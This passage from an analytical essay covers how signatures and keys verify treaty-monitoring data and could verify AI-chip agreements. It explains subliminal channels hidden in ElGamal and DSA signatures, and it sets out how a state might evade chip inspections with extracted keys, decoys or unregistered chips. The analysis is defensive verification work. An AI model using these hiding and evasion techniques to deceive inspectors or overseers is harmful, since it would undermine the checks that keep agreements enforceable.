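record = Sign(arbiter's key, Sign(host's key, Sign(monitor's key, readings)))

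Every party would have all the public keys, so any of them could check the whole chain. The units could use different algorithms. If the host published its private key, a forger would still need the other two. To disown a record, the host would have to accuse the monitor and the arbiter of conspiring against it, which is much harder to believe than a claim that a key was stolen.

| Scheme | When the host can check a message | Who could forge a record |
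|---|---|---|
| Shared secret | After it has left | The monitor, and the host once it has the key |
| Monitor's private key | Before it leaves | The monitor |
| Three chained units | Before it leaves | Only all three parties together |

Simmons (1988), in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, called this a complete technical solution, but he assumed that the only way to cheat was to manipulate the data. The signatures do not help if someone disturbs the ground around the sensor. And if the arbiter sided with the host, the monitor would still know that a record was genuine but might be unable to convince anyone else.

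### Messages hidden in valid signatures

Simmons found a gap in the host's check while studying another treaty problem. According to *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998), the United States was considering a way in 1978 to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. In the scheme described by ScienceBlogs (2018), trucks would move missiles and dummies between the silos, and each silo would have a sealed box containing a missile sensor and a cryptographic unit built by the Soviets.

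Simmons realised that the Soviet unit could hide information in its signatures. If a box revealed which silo it was in, the Soviet Union would know where to aim a first strike. The US National Security Agency accepted that the method worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent. The plan was eventually dropped, which Simmons attributed to its cost. A reader of ScienceBlogs doubted parts of his story and suggested that he had confused Minuteman with the later MX missile, but the weakness would be the same with either missile.

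The hidden channel exists because many signature methods use a fresh random number each time, so one message has many valid signatures. The signer can choose that number to carry a message. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, showed how to do this with the ElGamal method, in which a signature has two parts:

x = g^r mod p

y = (record − private key × x) / r mod (p − 1)

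Here g and p are public and r is the supposedly random number. Take p = 23, g = 5, a private key of 3 and a record with the value 6. The monitor's sensor can choose r to be 7 or 9:

| Hidden number r | Signature (x, y) | Result of the host's check |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | (17, 3) | Valid |
| 9 | (11, 19) | Valid |

The monitor knows the private key, so it can recover r. For the first signature, it computes 6 − 3 × 17 = −45, which is 21 modulo 22, and divides by 3 to get r = 7. The host sees only a valid signature on the correct record. With numbers of realistic size, the host can't compute r or tell whether the sensor chose it at random.

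A signer can also hide a few bits from someone who doesn't have the private key by trying different random numbers until the last bits of x match the message. Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues estimate in *The Newton Channel* that hiding ten bits, enough to identify one silo in 1,000, takes about a thousand tries.

Chaining the three signing units does not close this channel, because anyone can use the public keys to remove the arbiter's and the host's layers and recover the monitor's signature, along with anything hidden in it.

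The American standard DSA is closely related to ElGamal and has the same problem, which is the subject of *Subliminal Communication is Easy Using the DSA* (Simmons, 1994). Anderson and colleagues defended the standard's design because it closes another hidden channel that ElGamal leaves open. DSA is therefore safer than ElGamal for a suspicious host, but still not safe. A few years later, the organisation that monitors nuclear tests chose DSA for its stations.

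### How test-ban stations sign their data

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not yet in force, but most of the 337 planned facilities of its International Monitoring System already send data to Vienna. The design includes a primary seismic network of 50 stations and an auxiliary one of 120 (Bazarragchaa and Bianchi, 2025). Other stations monitor the oceans and the atmosphere for the sound of explosions or detect radioactive particles.

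Sandia helped shape the security of this system. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended public-key signatures because many countries would need to check the data. *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* also recommended signing commands sent to the stations and protecting the sensors from tampering. In *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System*, Craft proposed dividing control over the keys.

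Station operators now generate the keys. In April 2026, the CTBTO course *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations* taught operators to generate key pairs, submit certificate requests and install the certificates. Signatory states nominate the participants, so the people who create a station's key may well work for the host state, whereas in Simmons's borehole design the monitor created the key.

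Hardware reduces this risk. Guralp Systems' *CD1.1 User Manual* describes a security module that generates the key pair, holds the private key and signs the data from a particular digitiser, the instrument that turns the sensor's signal into numbers. But a dishonest operator could still use a laptop to generate the pair outside the module, as happened with Estonia's cards.

Witnesses can fill this gap. Crawford and Chadwick, in *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system operated by mutually distrusting*, parties, describe a procedure at an organisation they do not name. It is almost certainly the test-ban organisation, since its sensors, its signature standard and the project's start in 1999 all match. The procedure has four steps:

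1. A team at the station generates the key pair and satisfies itself that nothing went wrong.
2. The observers send the public key to a central office in messages that they have signed themselves.
3. Officials at the office check those signatures and confirm that the observers were at the station. A minimum number of officials have to approve.
4. The organisation's certificate authority then issues the station's certificate.

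The designers also considered splitting the authority's signing key, but several governments insisted on DSA, and there was no practical way to split a DSA key at the time. The officials therefore approve certificates jointly, but the key is not divided among them, so someone who controlled the authority's server could probably issue a certificate without them. The outline of the 2026 course does not mention observers or joint approval, so it is unclear how much of this procedure remains.

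### Replacing keys and detecting tampering

Crawford and Chadwick give the station keys a lifetime of at least five years. Under their preliminary plan for replacing a key, authorised staff send the station a signed command to generate a new key pair. The station signs its request for the new certificate with the old key, which stays in use until the certificate arrives. If a station can store only one key, the organisation can't authenticate the station's data during that wait. If a station generates a key without authorisation, the organisation suspends the station's data until someone visits to fix the problem.

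The algorithm has needed replacing too. The organisation adopted DSA in 1999 with 1024-bit keys, which no longer give an adequate safety margin, according to Miljanovic, Marty and colleagues in *Improvements to the Standard Station Interface (SSI) software* (2019). By 2018 staff had tested its successor, ECDSA, at stations in Brazil, Paraguay and Ukraine. The security modules already supported ECDSA and needed only an update. When the manufacturer stopped making those modules, which cost more than €1,000 each, the organisation added support for a €56 smart card. Miljanovic and colleagues also admit that handling keys and certificates had known shortcomings and often caused trouble during station setup.

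A protected station adds an alert to its data if someone opens it. Cutting the connection is conspicuous because the data stop, and replaying old data fails because each message contains information that exposes repeats. Scheduled maintenance also sets off the alerts, and staff compare them with published work plans. A host country that wanted to tamper with a station might therefore try during scheduled maintenance.

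The cable between the sensor and the signing device is another weak point. Crawford and Chadwick report that some underground and underwater installations could not sign data where they collected it, so someone who reached the cable could alter the readings before the station signed them. Sandia National Laboratories (2019) describes newer treaty sensors that sign data at the source, inside an enclosure that destroys the private key when it detects tampering.

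The monitoring system's main protection against a host disowning its data is the number of stations. A host could claim that someone had stolen one seismic station's key, but it would also have to explain why stations in other countries recorded the same explosion. The system doesn't use Simmons's three chained signatures.

### From a few hundred stations to millions of chips

An agreement on AI chips would raise the same problem. If an American company set the chips' identity keys and the United States accused another country of cheating, that country could call the signed reports American forgeries. Splitting a provisioning CA's key would not solve this, because that only limits who can certify a chip, not who can sign its reports. In Simmons's approach, each report would also need a signature from a device that the accused country had built.

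nacicankaya, in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, takes up a similar idea for an AI treaty. The aim is to build a network tap, a device that copies passing data, which both sides can trust even though each side trusts only its own processors. The proposed design uses passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light without any logic that could hide a trick, so that the two sides can check on each other.

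Hidden channels would also be a risk to a country that uses foreign chips, and Anderson and colleagues warn that even a narrow one can leak keys. If a chip's maker rigged it to hide ten bits in each signature, 26 signed reports would be enough to reveal a 256-bit identity key. The maker could then forge reports from that chip, and the owner would have no way to notice.

The monitoring system's other protections depend on its stations being few and fixed in place. An observer can watch a team generate one station's key, but at ten minutes each, a million chips would take one inspector more than 80 years of full-time work. A station that goes silent is suspicious, but chips go silent routinely when their owners switch them off, repair them or move them. An explosion also shakes the ground in other countries, where other sensors can record it, but a chip that trains a forbidden AI model in a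 hidden building leaves no comparable signal.

Although there were only a few hundred stations, just a quarter to a third of the sites were sending signed data about four years after the project began. Crawford and Chadwick found that even users who understood the system disliked the burden. Network taps would be closer to this precedent than chips are, because a data centre needs far fewer taps than chips, and the taps can stay in one place under seal.

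## What a state could do with the keys of AI chips

Suppose several states agree to declare their AI chips, and inspectors identify each chip by its identity key. They may check chips leaving the factory, waiting in a warehouse or running in a data centre. A boxed chip has no power and can't answer a challenge, so inspectors checking shipments or warehouses have to rely on seals, or unpack a few chips and switch them on.

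A state under inspection keeps the chips in its own buildings for years and may control some of the companies that certified them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), assumes that such a state spends billions of dollars on AI and perhaps billions more on defeating the checks.

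A state with the keys could clone declared chips and have inspectors check the copies while it used the real chips elsewhere. It could also create new identities for fake chips. If the agreement required it to scrap 5,000 old chips, for example, it could destroy 5,000 fakes with valid certificates and keep the originals. Or it could leave real chips out of its declaration.

### Four positions a state may hold

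| The state | Can it clone declared chips? | Can it mint identities? | Can it hide chips that nobody enrolled? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stole device keys | Yes, one chip per key | No | The keys don't help | One key answering in two places, or a physical test |
| Controls a provisioning CA | No | Yes | Only if it also controls the factory | A key missing from the register |
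| Holds the root key | No | Yes | Only if it also controls the factory | An unknown provisioning CA, or a key missing from the register |
| Can compel the manufacturer | Yes, if it can get copies of the secrets | Yes, and it can add them to the register | Yes | Independent counts at the factory, informers, intelligence |

A state that owns AI chips can extract their keys without access to the factory. TEE.fail reports extracting a key from an Intel server processor in about 15 minutes. At that pace, 5,000 keys would take 1,250 hours, or about three weeks for ten technicians. AI chips may be harder to attack, but outsiders wouldn't know how fast a state's laboratory works. Once the state has a chip's key, it can move the chip to a hidden site and leave a decoy in the rack, a cheap computer that answers with the copied key.

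A state that controls a provisioning certificate authority can create new chip identities, but it doesn't get any device keys, so it can't clone existing chips. It might gain this control by seizing the signing equipment in a factory on its territory.

A state with a stolen provisioning key would gain little from also having the root key. It could use the root key to create a new provisioning CA, but a verifier with a list of the manufacturer's real ones would notice. Identities minted with the stolen provisioning key would pass this check because they come from a CA on the list.

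A government that can compel the manufacturer is in the strongest position, because it could order the company to hand over any device secrets it had kept, sign false certificates and put false entries in the key register. If the chips generate their own keys, the company may have no copies to hand over, but the government could order it to change the next chip's design.

A state could also keep chips off the register. If a factory makes 101,000 chips and enrols 100,000, every check of the enrolled chips will succeed, and only an independent count can expose the other 1,000. Company records may not provide an independent count, because governments may be able to make companies falsify them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) warns of this and suggests registering chip factories and inspecting them at random for undeclared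 production.

### What a register adds to certificates

Suppose the state has declared 100,000 chips. It moves 5,000 of them to a hidden site and replaces each one in its original rack with a cheap computer. The inspectors then send a challenge to every declared chip.

| In the 5,000 racks | Result if inspectors check only certificates | Result if they also have a key register |
|---|---|---|
| Computers with minted identities | 100,000 valid answers | 5,000 unknown keys, and 5,000 registered chips missing |
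| Decoys with copied keys | 100,000 valid answers | 100,000 valid answers |

Certificates alone stop neither kind of fraud, and the register stops only the minted identities.

The register also has to be free of false keys. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests that each party monitoring the production of verification devices publish its own table of their public keys, so that anyone can compare the tables. If one government added a false key to its table, the other tables wouldn't contain it. This works only if the parties read the keys from the devices themselves, because if they all copied the manufacturer's list, any false keys in it would appear in every table.

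Chips made before the agreement are a harder problem, because nobody from the other side watched their production. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, cites an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chip makers' records and any existing government registries. They expect high coverage because a few large companies own most of the chips, but they doubt it could prove that no secret government data centre exists.

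### Finding 5,000 decoys among 100,000 chips

A remote challenge finds none of the 5,000 decoys, however often the inspectors repeat it. So they draw 60 chips at random from the register and visit them. If the inspectors can always recognise a decoy, the calculation is:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95 percent

Each chip they draw has a 95 percent chance of being real, and the chance that all 60 are real is only about 5 percent. Fewer decoys are harder to find:

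| Decoys among 100,000 chips | Chance that 60 inspections find one | Inspections needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 95 percent | About 60 |
| 2,048 | 71 percent | About 145 |
| 1,000 | 45 percent | About 300 |
| 100 | 6 percent | About 3,000 |

The number of inspections needed is roughly three divided by the share of decoys. For a given share, the size of the stock hardly matters, so 60 inspections would be enough to detect decoys if they made up 50,000 of a million chips. But a state that wants to hide a fixed number benefits from a large stock, because the decoys are a smaller share of it. If only 5,000 of the million chips were decoys, detecting them would take about 600 inspections.

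The second row is the number of chips that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model over 56 days, according to Petrie and Aarne. Leading developers use far more. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that frontier development was already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips. A small sample would probably catch a state that hid enough chips to match the leading developers, but it would probably miss a state that hid only 100, perhaps to run a stolen model.

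Inspectors can also raise their chances of finding a decoy by repeating the inspections. If each draw is independent of the last, 60 inspections every three months would have about a 91 percent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 decoys within a year.

The state can invalidate these figures without using any keys. If it is allowed to close its military sites to inspectors, it will put the decoys there. If it learns which chips the inspectors have drawn a day before they arrive, it may have time to bring the real ones back. Supermicro's alleged dummy servers passed inspection because the inspectors saw what someone had prepared for them.

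A state could also report missing chips as broken. Hardware fails often enough to make this plausible. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, Meta had 466 interruptions and attributed 78 percent of the unexpected ones to hardware problems. Aarne and Petrie recommend sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. The state would then have to hand over something that could pass for a broken chip, and the facility couldn't rely on the identity key to check it, because a dead chip can't prove that it holds the key.

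### How inspectors could recognise a decoy

The decoy gives the right answer to an identity challenge, so the inspectors need a task that only a real AI chip can do. One option is a test of computing performance:

1. The inspectors disconnect the machine from the network, so that it can't pass the work to a real chip elsewhere.
2. They give it a fresh random number, from which it generates two large square tables of numbers, A and B.
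3. They time how long it takes to multiply the tables and produce the result, C.
4. They choose a random column of numbers, x, and check on a laptop that A × (B × x) = C × x.

If each table has 50,000 rows and 50,000 columns, the multiplication takes about 2 × 50,000^3, or 250 trillion, operations. According to Petrie and Aarne, an H100 can do about 1,980 trillion simple operations per second, so at full speed it would need about an eighth of a second. A computer a hundredth as fast would need about 13 seconds. The check in step 4 takes only about 15 billion operations, and a wrong result would almost certainly fail it.

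A speed test alone may not expose a decoy. Aarne and Petrie point out that NVIDIA's best gaming GPUs are not dramatically less powerful for AI than its data-centre chips, so a decoy with a gaming GPU inside might come close. The inspectors should therefore also test how much memory the machine has, how fast it reads that memory, and how quickly it exchanges data with neighbouring chips. A decoy that passed all of these tests would be expensive, and the state would gain little from it, because it could have used the gaming GPUs for its secret project and left the declared chips where they were.

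A cheaper trick would be to take a real chip, such as chip 9, from another rack and connect it to a small computer that holds the key of chip 417. The small computer would pass the identity check and chip 9 would pass the speed test. To prevent this, the inspectors would have to stop all movement of chips before announcing the draw, or open the machine and confirm that the answer comes from the chip itself.

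Measuring electricity use is easier but less reliable. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so replacing 5,000 of them with decoys would lower power use by about 6.5 megawatts when all the chips should be working. The state could hide the drop by running electric heaters.

For doubtful cases, Baker and colleagues suggest checking a chip's specifications approximately by comparing it with known devices, or precisely by removing its layers one at a time and scanning them. The precise method destroys the chip, so inspectors could use it on only a few.

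Inspectors need more visits if their test misses some decoys. If they recognise only half of the decoys they examine, they would have a 78 percent chance of finding one of the 5,000 in 60 inspections, and would need about 120 inspections to get back to 95 percent. If they can't recognise decoys at all, they wouldn't find any even by inspecting every chip in the country.

### Chips that one government's companies vouch for

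NVIDIA designed most of the AI chips now in use and is subject to American law. In an agreement between the United States and China, the American government could therefore compel the company that certified many of both countries' chips.

If the American government obtained copies of the device keys, it could sign a false report that appeared to come from a chip in China, for example a report that the chip was running forbidden firmware. NVIDIA has not said whether such copies exist. The government could also order the company to revoke the certificates of honestly declared chips, which would make them fail their checks. China would notice a mass revocation but not the copying of keys. Even if the United States did neither, China could dismiss a genuine report as a forgery. Simmons foresaw the same problem with seismic records.

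China raised a related suspicion on 31 July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a chip for the Chinese market. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reported that the regulator asked for explanations and supporting documents. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) reported that the regulator's notice cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, apparently a reference to the Chip Security Act. The regulator also claimed that American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

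NVIDIA replied that its chips have no backdoors that "would give anyone a remote way to access or control them" (Tang (2025), *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor safety risks' in H20 chips*). The regulator's claims don't show that the H20 could be tracked or switched off, since the technology can be mature without NVIDIA having put it in this chip. But there was reason to worry about tracking, because members of Congress were openly trying to require it.

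An identity key alone can't report a chip's position or switch the chip off. However, the company that provisions the keys usually also signs the firmware, and new firmware could add both functions if the chip's owner installed it. NVIDIA's denial covers remote access and control, but not whether the American government could obtain copies of identity keys. China would have to trust that NVIDIA is telling the truth and that the American government won't obtain the keys.

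American inspectors would have no more reason to trust certificates issued only by Chinese companies than China has to trust NVIDIA's. The Chinese government could presumably compel Huawei, for example, as easily as the American government could compel NVIDIA. Baker and colleagues list Huawei among the companies that have built or announced confidential computing for their AI chips, a feature that normally relies on keys in the chip, but little is public about how Huawei provisions those keys.

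The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures NVIDIA's chips, so a company outside the United States knows roughly how many exist. If Chinese companies design, manufacture and certify a chip within China, no foreign company can count how many are made.

Each bloc could add its own certificate to the other's chips, as a Caliptra owner can, but that doesn't protect against copied keys. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two security processors, one from each bloc, that lock the device if their outputs don't match. Each bloc then needs to trust only its own processor and the enclosure around the circuit that compares the outputs. They also suggest that each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want enclosures that the other bloc can't open.

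### What proposals for verifying AI agreements assume about keys

Designers of verification schemes know that keys are a weak point. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its report lists tracking chip locations as its first example of a policy goal, and Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to track them. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, or the chips could prove their location remotely by signing timed challenges.

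The remote method fails if someone extracts a chip's private key, and Scher and Thiergart say it is unclear how well NVIDIA secured the H100's key. In November 2024, they thought existing chips were probably not secure against the most capable states and estimated that more secure ones were at least two years away. Those two years have now passed, and attacks on server processors since the estimate suggest that the problem is far from solved. Physical inspection doesn't require new chips, but it does require governments to admit inspectors.

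Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, and only one relies on security features built into the AI chips. That method needs a private key that the inspected state can't read or overwrite without leaving evidence. They doubt current chips meet this standard. One expert they interviewed said security researchers had been able to break the guarantees of every hardware security module they had got hold of. Replacing 4 million insecure GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

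The paper also considers the case where inspectors don't trust the company that designed the chip. It identifies secure key generation and the designer's power to sign firmware updates as problems. For the second, it says that a way to revoke keys "appears needed". Revocation would let the parties remove the designer's authority over updates, and it would help after a known theft. It can't deal with a secret copy of a device key, because nobody would know which key to revoke.

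Baker and colleagues would find hidden chips mainly by inspecting random samples from manufacture to destruction, possibly adding cameras and identifiers that are hard to fake. Keys have a supporting role, and inspectors could still learn something if the keys failed.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) would avoid some of the weaknesses of existing AI chips by adding a small, separate processor to monitor each chip. An enclosure around both would show signs of tampering or disable the chip if someone opened it. The monitoring processor would have its own keys and could be much simpler than an AI chip, and so easier to examine. Changes to its rules would need signatures from a set number of parties, so no single government could impose them.

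*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first part of the flexHEG study, describes the original form of this idea, a device so secure that no authority would need to know where it was or who owned it. The paper concludes that key aspects of this are probably infeasible at first. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose keeping random inspections and a register of devices. They would drop these only if the devices were perfectly tamper-proof and could always block violations, and if chips without the device were no longer a concern.

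They also pay close attention to the factory. Representatives of each major bloc would watch production, and chance would determine which laboratory tested each processor and which customer received it. Inspectors would examine about one finished device in 1,000. If someone had compromised 1,000 devices, the sample would include at least one of them with a probability of 63 percent:

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63 percent

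With ten compromised devices, the chance falls to 1 percent. That may be tolerable if cheating requires thousands of chips, but a single compromised device could be enough to steal a valuable AI model. As with decoys, a sample is useful only if the examination can recognise a bad device. Petrie and Aarne warn that states that help design or make the devices could introduce weaknesses that are very hard to find.

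*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes a scheme that also relies on separate hardware in data centres, and on a data centre that both sides have verified. The separate hardware still needs keys, because inspectors have to know that the device in the rack is the one they approved. But the parties can watch its production from the beginning, which is no longer possible for AI chips already in use.

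### Are keys of any use against a state?

A sceptic could argue that identity keys are useless against states, which have good laboratories and all the time they need. Some states also control the factories. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat even the best secure enclosures available today. On this argument, a state that had obtained the keys could move the chips and still answer remote challenges correctly, so an agreement that relied on those challenges would give false reassurance.

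The sceptic is right about an agreement without inspections. Scher and Thiergart want verification and enforcement to make violations vastly harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long, and three weeks of work by ten technicians falls far short of that.

Keys are more useful when inspectors can visit. If the chips had only serial-number stickers, the state could move the same few real chips from rack to rack ahead of the inspectors and relabel them each time. With keys, the device in the rack must also authenticate with the key of the chip the inspectors selected. Since the state can't predict which chips they will select, it must prepare a copied key in advance for every chip it has removed.

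That takes technicians, drivers and a secret building for the chips, and anyone involved might reveal it. Baker and colleagues include informers, interviews and intelligence work among their six methods partly because these can expose attempts to defeat the technical methods.

Petrie and Aarne don't expect perfect security. They ask whether cheating costs more than it gains. If p is the chance of getting caught, and a state that is caught loses what it gained, cheating pays on average only if:

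(1 − p) × gain > p × penalty

With 5,000 decoys and 60 inspections, p is about 95 percent, so cheating would be worthwhile only if the gain were more than 19 times the penalty. With 1,000 decoys, p is about 45 percent, and cheating would be worthwhile even if the gain were slightly smaller than the penalty. Inspectors could respond by making 300 visits, a modest effort for an agreement of this importance.

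The view that keys make cheating harder is therefore the stronger one, provided that inspectors can enter without much warning and can recognise a decoy. Keys and inspections work best against a state that buys its chips abroad, since it has no say in which chips are registered. A state that makes its own chips can leave some off the register, and inspectors who use the register to choose which chips to check will never check those. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 factories can make cutting-edge AI chips, so inspectors could count the chips there before anyone could hide them.
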